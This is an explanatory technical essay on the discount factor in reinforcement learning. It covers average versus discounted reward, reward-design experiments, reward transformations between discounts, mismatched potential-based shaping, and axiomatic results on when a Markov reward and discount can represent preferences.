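A task that never ends has no undiscounted total reward, so its designers usually make the discount part of the goal. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning is Not an Optimization Problem* that a discounted goal often fails to define a best policy. By the usual definition, an optimal policy has a discounted return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. A large problem has too many states for that, so the agent uses a network that can represent only some policies, and the optimal policy is usually not among them.

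Among the policies that remain, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others. Knox gives the example of a grid where each step has a reward of −1. One policy has a higher expected return from a yellow cell, but another does better from an aqua cell. If the network can't represent a policy that is best from both cells, neither of the two is optimal.

The same difficulty arises for a robot with poor sensors. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it collects, and each job starts at place A or place B with equal chance. The robot can't tell the places apart, so it must always turn left or always turn right. From A, it reaches the parcel in two steps by turning left and six by turning right, and from B these numbers are swapped. Turning left therefore has the higher discounted return from A and turning right from B, so neither is better under the usual definition.

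An obvious fix is to compare policies by a weighted average of their values across states. Weighting by the distribution of start states makes every pair of policies comparable. Naik and colleagues object that this puts too much weight on the beginning of the agent's lifetime, since an agent that runs for years may never return to its start states.

Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run. With these weights, the discount factor γ doesn't affect how policies rank. If the agent's state follows its long-run distribution now, it will follow the same distribution on every later step, so each step has the same expected reward, r̄. The weighted return is then r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, policies rank by r̄. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximize the average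 reward per step directly.

The paper's title claims somewhat more than this argument supports. Once the designer fixes a distribution of start states, maximizing the expected discounted return is a well-defined optimization problem, even for a network with limited capacity. The dispute is over whether it is the right problem. It may well be for an owner who earns interest on early income, but a goal that largely ignores everything after the first few hours is hard to defend when someone wants a data center cooled reliably for decades.

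The average also ignores any one-time loss, however large, because its effect shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. Suppose policy A earns 1.01 on every step but loses an extra 100 on the first, while policy B earns 1 on every step. A has the higher average. If A earned exactly 1 per step and still lost the 100, the two would tie, although B is plainly better. In an episodic task that stays at zero reward after it ends, the average can't distinguish between policies at all, because every policy averages zero.

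Dewanto and Gallagher suggest restarting the episode automatically, with one extra step for the reset, so that the average reward becomes informative again. This can change the goal, because a shorter episode can then rank above one with a higher total reward. Counting the reset step, an episode that earns 8 in three steps averages 2 per step, while one that earns 5 in a single step averages 2.5.

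David Blackwell's 1962 work connects discounted and average reward. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal from every state for all discounts close enough to 1, because the ranking of policies switches only finitely many times as the discount changes. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, always maximizes the average reward. Blackwell optimality also breaks ties between policies with the same average reward.

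Policies A and B show how. The difference between their returns is

D(γ) = −100 + 0.01/(1 − γ)

As γ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, so the option with the higher average eventually ranks first. If the averages are equal, the second term is zero and the ranking depends only on the initial loss. But A ranks above B only when γ exceeds 0.9999, far above the values usually used in training. For this reason, Naik and colleagues doubt that Blackwell's result justifies discounting in practice. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

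Dewanto and Gallagher got somewhat more encouraging results in one small navigation task, where the threshold was about 0.83. Training with a discount factor near that value reached the best average reward, and was faster than training with one close to 1. But the threshold varied even between versions of the same task, so 0.83 is no guide to other problems.

Algorithms that optimize average reward have existed since Schwartz introduced R-learning in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning subtracts the average reward from each reward before updating its estimates, which would otherwise grow without bound.

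The theory of average-reward learning is harder than the theory for discounted returns. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) traces the difficulty to the equations that define the state values. Adding 5 to every value in the average-reward equations adds 5 to both sides, so they have no unique solution. With γ = 0.9, the same change would add 5 to one side and 4.5 to the other, so the equations would no longer hold. The first proof that a standard method converges avoided this problem by assuming a condition that fails even when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state.

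Researchers have since made progress on average-reward learning. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) develops guarantees for one family of policy-improvement methods directly in the average-reward setting, because bounds adapted from discounted theory can fail there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists many fundamental statistical questions about average-reward learning as open.

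Reward centering is a compromise that keeps the discount but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward. If the average reward is 1, every state's value includes the same constant, about 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Centering removes this constant, so the network has to learn only the differences between states. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses centering to train simulated robots without periodic restarts, but performance still declines in some tasks at large values of γ.

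### Reward functions tuned to one discount

Designers often adjust a reward function until an agent trained at a particular discount behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. It also tested whether reward functions designed this way still work when the discount changes.

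The test task, Hungry-Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then go back to the water to drink. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

Each reward function assigns a number to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues chose the numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded functions that obviously favor drinking over eating, which left 5,196. For each function, they trained ten agents per setting with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They then ranked the functions by the agents' true success over 2,000 training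 episodes.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last column below converts this correlation into the approximate percentage of pairs of reward functions that two rankings put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
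|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

Knowing which reward functions worked well at one discount barely helped predict which would work at another. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, agents using it averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 well-fed steps at γ = 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. The best function at γ = 0.99 ignored thirst, giving 0.5 whenever the agent was fed and −0.05 whenever it was hungry. The best function at γ = 0.5 gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0 for being only thirsty and −1 for being hungry.

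Changing the discount in this experiment affects both which policies have the highest return and how easily the algorithm finds them, and the correlations don't separate the two effects. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, has no effect on how returns rank policies, yet changing it scrambled the ranking of reward functions about as much as changing the discount did. The low correlations therefore show that success at one discount is poor evidence that a reward function specifies the task correctly, but they don't show that the discount changed the goal in most cases.

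Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, including the discount. The plain measure of success would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent.

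The researchers computed the optimal policy for each participant's submitted reward and discount together, and scored it by undiscounted success. The submissions produced the right behavior 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners, so most of the experts had submitted a pair that failed to encode the task. Many had also tuned their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the adjacent-corner layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

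The invalid rewards arose mainly because most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by desirability, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards was to drink forever, although the order looks sensible given that an agent has to drink before it can eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, while one that leaves for the food risks −1 on each step of the way back once it is thirsty again.

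Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, and then submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that condition. With food and water in opposite corners, that function's optimal policy left the agent hungry.

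## Can a different reward make up for the wrong discount?

An engineer who has to train at a lower discount than the goal requires could try to compensate by changing the reward. This can work if only the best behavior matters. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, and for any two discounts strictly between 0 and 1, some new reward makes the same policies optimal at the new discount as the old reward did at the old one. But if the ranking of the other trajectories and policies matters too, generally no new reward preserves that ranking.

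### Moving the best behavior to another discount

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in a yard, 0 in a tunnel and 2 in a warehouse. It starts in the yard, where at each step it can stay or enter the tunnel, which leads to the warehouse, where it remains. Staying in the yard forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ) and leaving at once has a return of 1 + 2γ²/(1 − γ), so leaving ranks higher when γ is above 0.5. At the designer's discount of 0.9, the return is 17.2 for leaving and 10 for staying. But if the algorithm uses a discount of 0.4, the return is 1.53 for leaving and 1.67 for staying, so a well-trained robot stays in the yard.

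Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that a different reward can correct this. They start from V(s), the highest expected return available from state s at the original discount γ. The new reward for a state, for use with the new discount γ*, is V(s) minus γ* times the expected V of the next state under an optimal policy. In matrix form,

R′ = (I − γ*T)V

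where V lists the values of all the states, T holds the transition probabilities under an optimal policy, and I is the identity matrix. For the robot, with γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.4, the numbers are:

| Place | Old reward | V at γ = 0.9 | New reward for γ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1 | 17.2 | 17.2 − 0.4 × 18 = 10 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 18 | 18 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 20 | 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12 |

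With the new reward and a discount of 0.4, leaving the yard has a return of 17.2 again, and staying has 16.7.

The old values satisfy V = R + γTV, so the new reward also equals R + (γ − γ*)TV. It adds back the part of the next state's value that the lower discount removes. In the tunnel, the next state is worth 20 and the discount falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the new reward is higher by 0.5 × 20 = 10. The optimal values therefore stay the same at the new discount. The optimal actions also stay the same, because the reward here depends only on the current state and so the best action is always the one with the highest expected next value.

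However, the designer needs V to build the new reward, and finding V requires solving the original problem at the original discount. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable reward exists but doesn't make it easier to find. The new reward also shows the goal less clearly, since the yard and the tunnel now have the same reward. And the margin between leaving and staying has shrunk from 7.2 to about 0.5, so an agent that learns imperfectly is more likely to choose the wrong one.

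Some tasks need no correction for a wrong discount. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that if every action has only one possible result, and the reward is 1 in a single goal state and 0 everywhere else, the same policies are optimal at every discount between 0 and 1. This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one action reaches the goal on the next step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never does, while a safe route always reaches it in two steps. The gamble is worth γ/2 times the value of being at the goal and the safe route is worth γ² times that value, so the safe route is better only when γ is above 1/2.

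### What happens to the other policies

Counting the mistakes of policies that aren't optimal helps show how the new reward ranks them. An action's shortfall is the best expected next value available minus the expected next value after that action, both measured by V. An optimal action has a shortfall of zero. In the yard, staying leads to a state worth 17.2 when a state worth 18 was available, so its shortfall is 0.8.

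Under the original reward, R(s) is V(s) minus γ times the best expected next value. Substituting this into the expected return of any policy and collecting terms gives

expected return = V(start) − Σ γ^(t+1) × expected shortfall at step t

The same steps work for R′, with γ* in place of γ. Returns under R′ and γ* therefore penalize each policy for the same mistakes as before but weight them by γ*. A policy without mistakes keeps its return of V(start). For policies that make mistakes, the relative weight of early and late mistakes changes, which can change how those policies rank.

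*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a four-state example of such a change. The optimal action from the start leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. Another action leads to a dead end with no reward. A third leads to a side state and then back to the start, also with no reward, so an agent that keeps choosing it loops forever. Under the original reward, the dead end and the loop both have a return of 0, whatever the discount.

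If the original discount is 0.5 and the new one is 0.9, the start is worth 1, the rewarding state 2 and the side state 0.5. Entering the dead end is a single mistake with a shortfall of 2, while going round the loop is a mistake with a shortfall of 1.5 on every other step. At 0.5, each trajectory's mistakes lower its return by exactly 1 in total, so the two tie at 0. At 0.9, the single mistake lowers the return by 1.8 and the repeated ones lower it by 7.1, so the dead end returns −0.8 and the loop −6.1. Giving the side state a reward of 0.1 turns the broken tie into a reversal, with the loop slightly above the dead end under the original reward and discount and well below it under the new ones.

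Engineers more often lower the discount than raise it, which reverses the error. Lowering the discount in the tied example from 0.9 to 0.5 gives the loop a return of 7.7 and the dead end a return of 4, compared with 9 for the optimal policy, so going in circles looks nearly as good as reaching the reward. For the same reason, a reward inferred from someone's best behavior under the wrong discount can explain that behavior perfectly and still misrank everything else.

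This example rules out only one way of building the new reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether another transformation could preserve the whole ordering of policies, which orderings are possible in a given environment, and whether the discount affects them.

### Why no reward can always restore the ranking

A small example shows that the discount limits which rankings are possible. Suppose the reward on each step depends only on whether a dog receives a treat. One trajectory has a treat now and no others, and the second has a treat on each of the next two steps and no others. With a reward of 1 for a treat and 0 otherwise, the returns are 1 and γ + γ². The single treat ranks higher exactly when γ + γ² is below 1, which means γ is below about 0.618.

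Now let the reward be any number u for a step with a treat and any number w for a step without one. The difference between the two returns is

(u + γw + γ²w) − (w + γu + γ²u) = (u − w)(1 − γ − γ²)

The later steps are the same in both trajectories, so they cancel. Multiplying both rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to both leaves the sign of u − w unchanged. At γ = 0.9 the second factor is −0.71, so the single early treat can rank higher only if u is less than w. But then receiving no treats would rank above receiving one. More complicated transformations don't help, because any function of the old reward still takes only two values.

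The same limit applies to policies. Consider an environment with two states, one with a treat and one without, in which the agent starts without. The available actions allow these three policies:

| Policy | Chance of getting a treat on the next step, if without one | Chance of another treat on the next step, if it has one | Return at γ = 0.3 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
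| Patient | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 6.5 |
| Idle | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

The returns use a reward of 1 in the treat state and 0 in the other, which gives the order eager, patient, idle, from best to worst, at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.9, every reward function that gives more in the treat state produces the order patient, eager, idle, and every one that gives less produces idle, eager, patient. If the two states have equal rewards, all three trajectories tie. So no reward function on these two states can reproduce the γ = 0.3 order at γ = 0.9.

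This answers two of the open questions, at least for rewards that depend only on the state. No transformation of the reward preserves the policy ordering in every environment, and the discount affects which orderings are possible. A reward that also depends on the action has more numbers to adjust and can sometimes do better. The example doesn't solve the harder problem of describing exactly which orderings each discount allows in a given environment.

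### Rewards that depend on time or history

The treat example relies on a treat having the same reward whenever it arrives. If the reward can depend on time, the designer can cancel one discount and put in another. To get the ranking for γ while the algorithm uses γ*, the designer multiplies the reward after t steps of delay by (γ/γ*)^t. The algorithm then multiplies it by γ*^t, which leaves the original reward times γ^t. If the wanted discount is 0.5 and the actual one is 0.9, treats on the first three steps get rewards of 1, 0.56 and 0.31 before the algorithm discounts them. Every trajectory then has the return it would have had at 0.5, so every ranking of trajectories and lotteries is the same too.

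*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses this idea for tasks with a known time limit and an undiscounted goal, where the new reward is r/γ^t. In one of its examples, going left gives 0.5 on each of two steps, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but going left has the higher discounted return at any γ below 1/3. At γ = 0.2, the discounted returns are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. Dividing each path's second reward by 0.2 makes the discounted returns equal the undiscounted totals, which are 1 for left and 2 for right.

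This works only if the agent knows the current time step, so the time step has to be part of the state. The rewards can also become enormous. With a discount of 0.99, a reward on the 1,000th step has to be about 23,000 times its original size. With a discount of 0.9, the factor is about 5 × 10^45. Rewards on such different scales would make a network hard to train, so the exact correction is practical only for short tasks or small changes in the discount.

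Tessler and Mannor use three trajectories to show that even a time-dependent reward can fail when the discount is exactly 0. Two of the trajectories share a first step and then diverge, ending with totals of 2 and −1. The third takes a different first step and has a total of 1, so it should rank between them. But at γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the two that share a first step must tie, and the third can't rank between them.

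A reward that depends on history can also make up for the wrong discount. Suppose a first treat is worth 1 and a second only 0.1. At γ = 0.9, one treat now has a return of 1 and treats at each of the next two steps have a return of 0.9 + 0.081 = 0.981, so the early treat ranks higher, although an extra treat still raises the return. If trajectories end, the designer could instead give no reward until the last step, then choose a final reward that produces whatever return they want. This can reproduce any ranking that returns can represent, at any discount above 0. But the agent would have to remember everything relevant to the final reward, and would get no guidance along the way. The designer would also have to score every trajectory, which is most of the work that a step-by-step reward is supposed to save.

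### Learning a substitute reward

Since the exact corrections need either the solution of the original problem or huge rewards, Tessler and Mannor propose learning a substitute reward while the agent trains, a method they call reward tweaking. The algorithm stores the agent's trajectories with their original rewards. It then draws pairs of stretches from these trajectories and compares their undiscounted totals of the original reward. It adjusts the substitute reward so that the stretch with the higher total also has the higher discounted sum of substitute rewards. The agent trains only on the substitute.

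The adjustment is a form of logistic regression that uses the difference between two stretches' discounted sums to predict which stretch should rank higher. Methods that learn a reward from human comparisons work in much the same way, but here the original reward already determines the right order, so nobody has to supply judgments.

Tessler and Mannor first illustrate substitute rewards on a grid where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the right-hand wall. Each step gives −1, except in a puddle in the middle, where it gives −0.5. The best total is −6.5, but at discounts below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original reward stays in the puddle and ends up with −11. For this task, they computed the substitute from the optimal values instead of learning it. The formula is essentially the same as for R′, except that the values depend on the time left. At low discounts,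 an agent looking only one step ahead would reach the wall using the substitute. As the discount falls, the substitute has to carry more information about the future, which makes the agent's problem easier but the reward harder to learn.

Tessler and Mannor's main experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The agents learned with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and each setting was run five times. With the original reward, performance was best at a discount of about 0.99. It was worse at lower discounts because the agents were shortsighted, and worse at higher ones because training became unstable. Reward tweaking improved performance at every discount up to and including 0.99, where it raised the average total from about 3,200 to about 3,400, or 6%. It did not reduce the instability at higher discounts.

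The gain at 0.99 is small for an average of five runs, so the improvement across the lower discounts is better evidence that the method works. Results also varied more between runs as the discount fell, as one would expect if the substitute reward is harder to learn at lower discounts. To save computation, the algorithm compared stretches of at most 100 steps, so the network had to extrapolate to the rest of a 1,000-step episode. Even so, the method took considerably more computing time than ordinary training. It therefore makes most sense where experience is hard to collect, or where the usable discounts are far too low for the task.

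Tessler and Mannor also argue that planning with a substitute reward at a lower discount protects against errors in a model of the environment. If all the errors are in the last L steps of a T-step task, Tessler and Mannor's bound on the resulting loss contains the factor γ^(T−L), which is tiny for a long task. But the bound is also proportional to the largest substitute reward. If the substitute is r/γ^t and the original rewards stay about the same size, the substitute's late rewards grow fast enough to cancel the benefit. The protection depends on finding a substitute with moderate rewards.

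### Changes that are safe at one discount

When the discount stays fixed, several changes to the reward preserve the ordering of policies. A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or use potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero in terminal states or, in endless tasks, bounded. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, each Φ(next state) cancels the −Φ(state) of the following step, so only −Φ(start) remains.

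If the reward depends on the next state, the designer can also redistribute it among the possible next states without changing its expected value. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Changing the rewards from 4 for X and 0 for Y to 2 for each leaves the average the same, so every policy keeps its expected return. But a trajectory through X may no longer rank above one through Y. Redistribution therefore preserves the ordering of policies as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, but it can change the ordering of trajectories.

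Shaping has a hidden dependence on the discount. Suppose a designer builds the shaping term with γ′, but the algorithm or the evaluation uses γ. The added return is then

Σ γ^t [γ′Φ(s(t+1)) − Φ(s(t))] = −Φ(s(0)) + (γ′ − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s(t+1))

where s(t) is the state after t steps. The first term is the same for all trajectories from a given start. The second depends on which states the trajectory visits and when, so it can change the ranking. It vanishes for every Φ only when γ′ = γ. The agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues use is unaffected by shaping on the same condition.

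A designer can easily make this mistake by rewarding progress as a plain difference, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), which is correct shaping only for γ′ = 1. Suppose a robot starts where Φ is 0 and moves on its first step to a spot beside the goal, where Φ is 10. It can wait there for as long as it likes. Entering the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, and the terminal state has a Φ of 0. At γ = 0.9 the returns are:

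| Robot enters the goal | No shaping | Shaping built for 0.9 | Shaping built for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On step 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| On step 11 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The mismatched shaping term reverses the whole ranking of trajectories, whereas the correct one leaves every return unchanged. With plain differences, the robot gets 10 for approaching the goal, 0 for waiting and 5 − 10 = −5 for going in. Discounting shrinks that final loss the longer the robot waits.

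If Φ never exceeds M in size, the leftover term is at most |γ′ − γ|M/(1 − γ). For plain differences this bound equals M at every γ below 1, so moving the discount closer to 1 doesn't tighten it. Shaping built for 0.9 but judged at 0.99 can be off by as much as 9M. Without a discount, the leftover term can grow without limit as episodes get longer. Shaping built for 0.99 then leaves −0.01Φ on every step, so an agent that spends 1,000 steps in states where Φ is 10 loses 100 from its total. An engineer who trains with a shaped reward at one discount and evaluates at another should therefore leave the shaping terms out of the evaluation or rebuild them for the second discount.

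## Can every consistent ranking be expressed with a reward and one fixed discount?

A designer can choose both the reward and the discount to fit a person's preferences. Economists and computer scientists have worked out conditions on the preferences, called axioms, under which a fitting pair exists. Some sensible preferences fail these conditions, so no reward function with a single fixed γ can express them.

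### Expected utility and stationarity

The usual starting point is the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. It places four conditions on how a person ranks lotteries, which here are lotteries over trajectories:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, though they may tie.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
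- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers driving to staying parked must still prefer it if, either way, there is a 30% chance that the car gets towed first.
- Continuity: if A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A crash can't be so bad that no chance of one, however small, is worth taking for the sake of a trip.

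If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u, which assigns a number to each whole trajectory. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can always define a step's reward as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. An ordinary reward function is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Such a function exists only if the preferences also treat time in a regular way.

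The classic condition on time is stationarity, which comes from Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, a paper on infinite streams of consumption with no randomness. Stationarity requires that if two streams begin with the same item, a person ranks them the same way after dropping that item and moving everything else one period earlier. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, fix some technical faults in the original argument, such as an unintended implication that utility must be bounded. They add a second condition, that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. These two conditions, together with some technical ones, hold exactly when the person ranks streams by a discounted sum with one constant γ between 0 and 1.

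The second condition lets the value of a stream split into a part for its first item and a part for the rest. By stationarity, a delay of one period leaves the ranking of the rest as it was, so the delay can only rescale its value. If V(x) is the value of stream x, then putting an item a in front of it gives

V(a, then x) = u(a) + γV(x)

Applying this rule again to x, and so on, produces the usual discounted sum. Bleichrodt and colleagues also prove that γ is unique. A person's ranking of all such streams therefore determines the discount, and a designer who picks a different one can't compensate by changing u.

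### A discount that depends on the state and action

Koopmans's streams have no chance events and no agent choosing actions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, brings in both by ranking prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The paper uses seven axioms. Four are the expected-utility conditions in slightly different form, and the others are:

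- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that differ only in situations that never arise are equally good.
- Dynamic consistency: the person ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same order before the action as after it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets ever closer in utility to following the first policy forever, as n grows.

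From these axioms Pitis derives a rule for the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following a policy:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U of the next state

Dynamic consistency means that the person's utilities before and after the action rank the same lotteries in the same order. This is possible only if the utility before the action equals the utility after it times a positive number, plus a constant. The constant is the reward R and the multiplier is the discount Γ. The argument applies to each state-action pair separately, so Γ can depend on both the state and the action.

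An example shows why it may have to. An agent walks forever along a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. A person assigns these utilities:

| Start | Stay forever | Leave at once and end on the low path | Walk one step, then leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| High path | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Middle path | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Low path | 100 | – | – |

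With a fixed discount factor γ, staying on a path forever is worth its reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Walking one more step before leaving is therefore worth (1 − γ) times the value of staying forever plus γ times the value of leaving at once. On the middle path, 70 = (1 − γ) × 0 + γ × 80, so γ must be 0.875. On the high path, 60 = (1 − γ) × 50 + γ × 70, so γ must be 0.5, and no single γ fits both paths. Pitis proves that if the rewards fit the two right-hand columns at any fixed γ below 1, they wrongly rank staying on the middle path forever above staying on the high path forever. At γ = 0.9, for example, staying forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, instead of 0 and 50.

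Yet the person's utilities satisfy all seven axioms. We can reproduce them exactly with a discount of 0.5 for walking on the high path, 0.875 for walking on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

Pitis's discount can even exceed 1 for a time. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle one, from which it then jumps to the low path. Let each attempt have a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. The utility of always trying to stay up is then

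U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. This is finite because the agent remains on the high path only half the time, so each further step there has an effective weight of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A discount above 1 means that what happens next matters more to the person when judged from before the action than from after it.

Earlier economists ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. With such a discount, repeating an action often enough would push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that some conceivable trajectories can't happen, such as a chess game in which White plays the pawn move e4 on every turn, and that nobody needs to rank them.

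A designer who keeps γ fixed can still make the right policy optimal, using essentially the construction of Turner and colleagues. But the resulting reward may misrank other policies, such as the two endless walks on the cliff. Pitis also concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people about prospects, since nobody in real life chooses between starting states.

### How much a delay shrinks a preference

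Bowling and colleagues need only one condition on time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two continuations must shrink the person's preference between them by a factor γ(step), which depends only on that step.

Suppose that a robot could go on to make a delivery, with a utility of 10, or do a small job, with a utility of 3. The delivery leads by 7. An idle step with a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.5 changes the utilities to 4 and 0.5, so the lead shrinks to 3.5. A ranking contains no such numbers, but it does contain lotteries, and the paper uses these to state the condition. The person must be indifferent between two gambles:

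- a 2/3 chance of the idle step followed by the delivery, and a 1/3 chance of the small job at once
- a 2/3 chance of the idle step followed by the small job, and a 1/3 chance of the delivery at once

Both have an expected utility of about 3.67. For other discount factors, the chances are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). When γ = 1, both chances are 1/2, and the person doesn't mind which of two equally likely outcomes is delayed, even if one is far better than the other.

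To turn this into a reward, let one of the two continuations be an empty history with a utility of 0. The condition then reduces to

u(step, then A) = u(step) + γ(step) × u(A)

so u(step) serves as the reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over finite histories meet the four expected-utility conditions and this one exactly when a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them. The discount depends on the step because the condition applies to each kind of step separately. Unlike Pitis's, it can't exceed 1.

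A single fixed discount works only when the person weights the future by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 1, the person cares about total undiscounted reward or, in an endless task, average reward. If the factor is constant until the final step and 0 there, the task is an ordinary discounted episode.

One can check whether the discount factor is constant by comparing the value of taking a step once with the value of taking it twice, since γ(step) = u(twice)/u(once) − 1. If one lap of a patrol is worth 10 and two laps are worth 18, the factor for a lap is 0.8. If one charging stop is worth 4 and two are worth 6, the factor for a stop is 0.5, so no fixed discount fits both.

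### Rankings that no reward and discount can express

With a discount that varies by step, a designer can express the cliff preferences and many others, but not those in which the best continuation depends on what the agent has already done. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the only good trajectories use each action once. The example could describe a robot that must water a plant exactly once in two days and whose state records only the day.

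Let w1 and w2 be the rewards for watering on days 1 and 2, and n1 and n2 the rewards for not watering. The two good trajectories have returns of w1 + γn2 and n1 + γw2. The two bad ones have returns of w1 + γw2 and n1 + γn2. The two pairs have the same total return, so the good trajectories can't both rank above both bad ones.

The paper's main theorem treats γ as a fixed part of the environment. In a further proposition, the designer can also choose γ, but the example remains inexpressible because the two totals are equal at every γ. Bowling and colleagues explain that the example violates temporal γ-indifference. The person prefers a dry day after a day with watering, and prefers watering after a dry day, so the first day reverses the preference instead of shrinking it. Recording in the state whether the plant has already been watered fixes the problem.

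Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and looked for a reward that would make exactly those policies optimal. Some of the sets had no such reward. With γ fixed, the return is a linear function of the rewards, so their algorithm can use linear programming to find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

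A person's attitude to risk may also be the obstacle. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward-design result of Bowling and colleagues to objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns. The agent's state includes a running balance, called the stock. After each reward, the agent adds the reward to the stock and divides the result by γ.

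Suppose a person wants a return of at least 5 and doesn't care about any surplus. The stock starts at −5, and the person ranks policies by the expected value of f(return − 5), where f(x) is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Ávila Pires and colleagues replace each reward with α × f(new stock) − f(old stock), and use α as the discount. If the original discount γ is 0.9, α is also 0.9. An agent that receives 3 twice has an original return of 5.7. Its new rewards are 3 and 2.22, for a return of 5, which leaves out the surplus of 0.7.

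For functions with f(0) = 0, this works only if f(γx) = αf(x) for every x. The shortfall function satisfies this condition with α = γ. A person who wants the return to be close to a target might use −x², which satisfies it with α = γ², so an original discount of 0.9 becomes 0.81. In the paper, this case applies only to tasks of limited length. An exponential utility function, a common model of risk aversion, does not satisfy the condition for any γ below 1. A rule that treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable does not work either, because it violates independence. Adding the same unacceptable risk to a good option and a bad one makes them tie.

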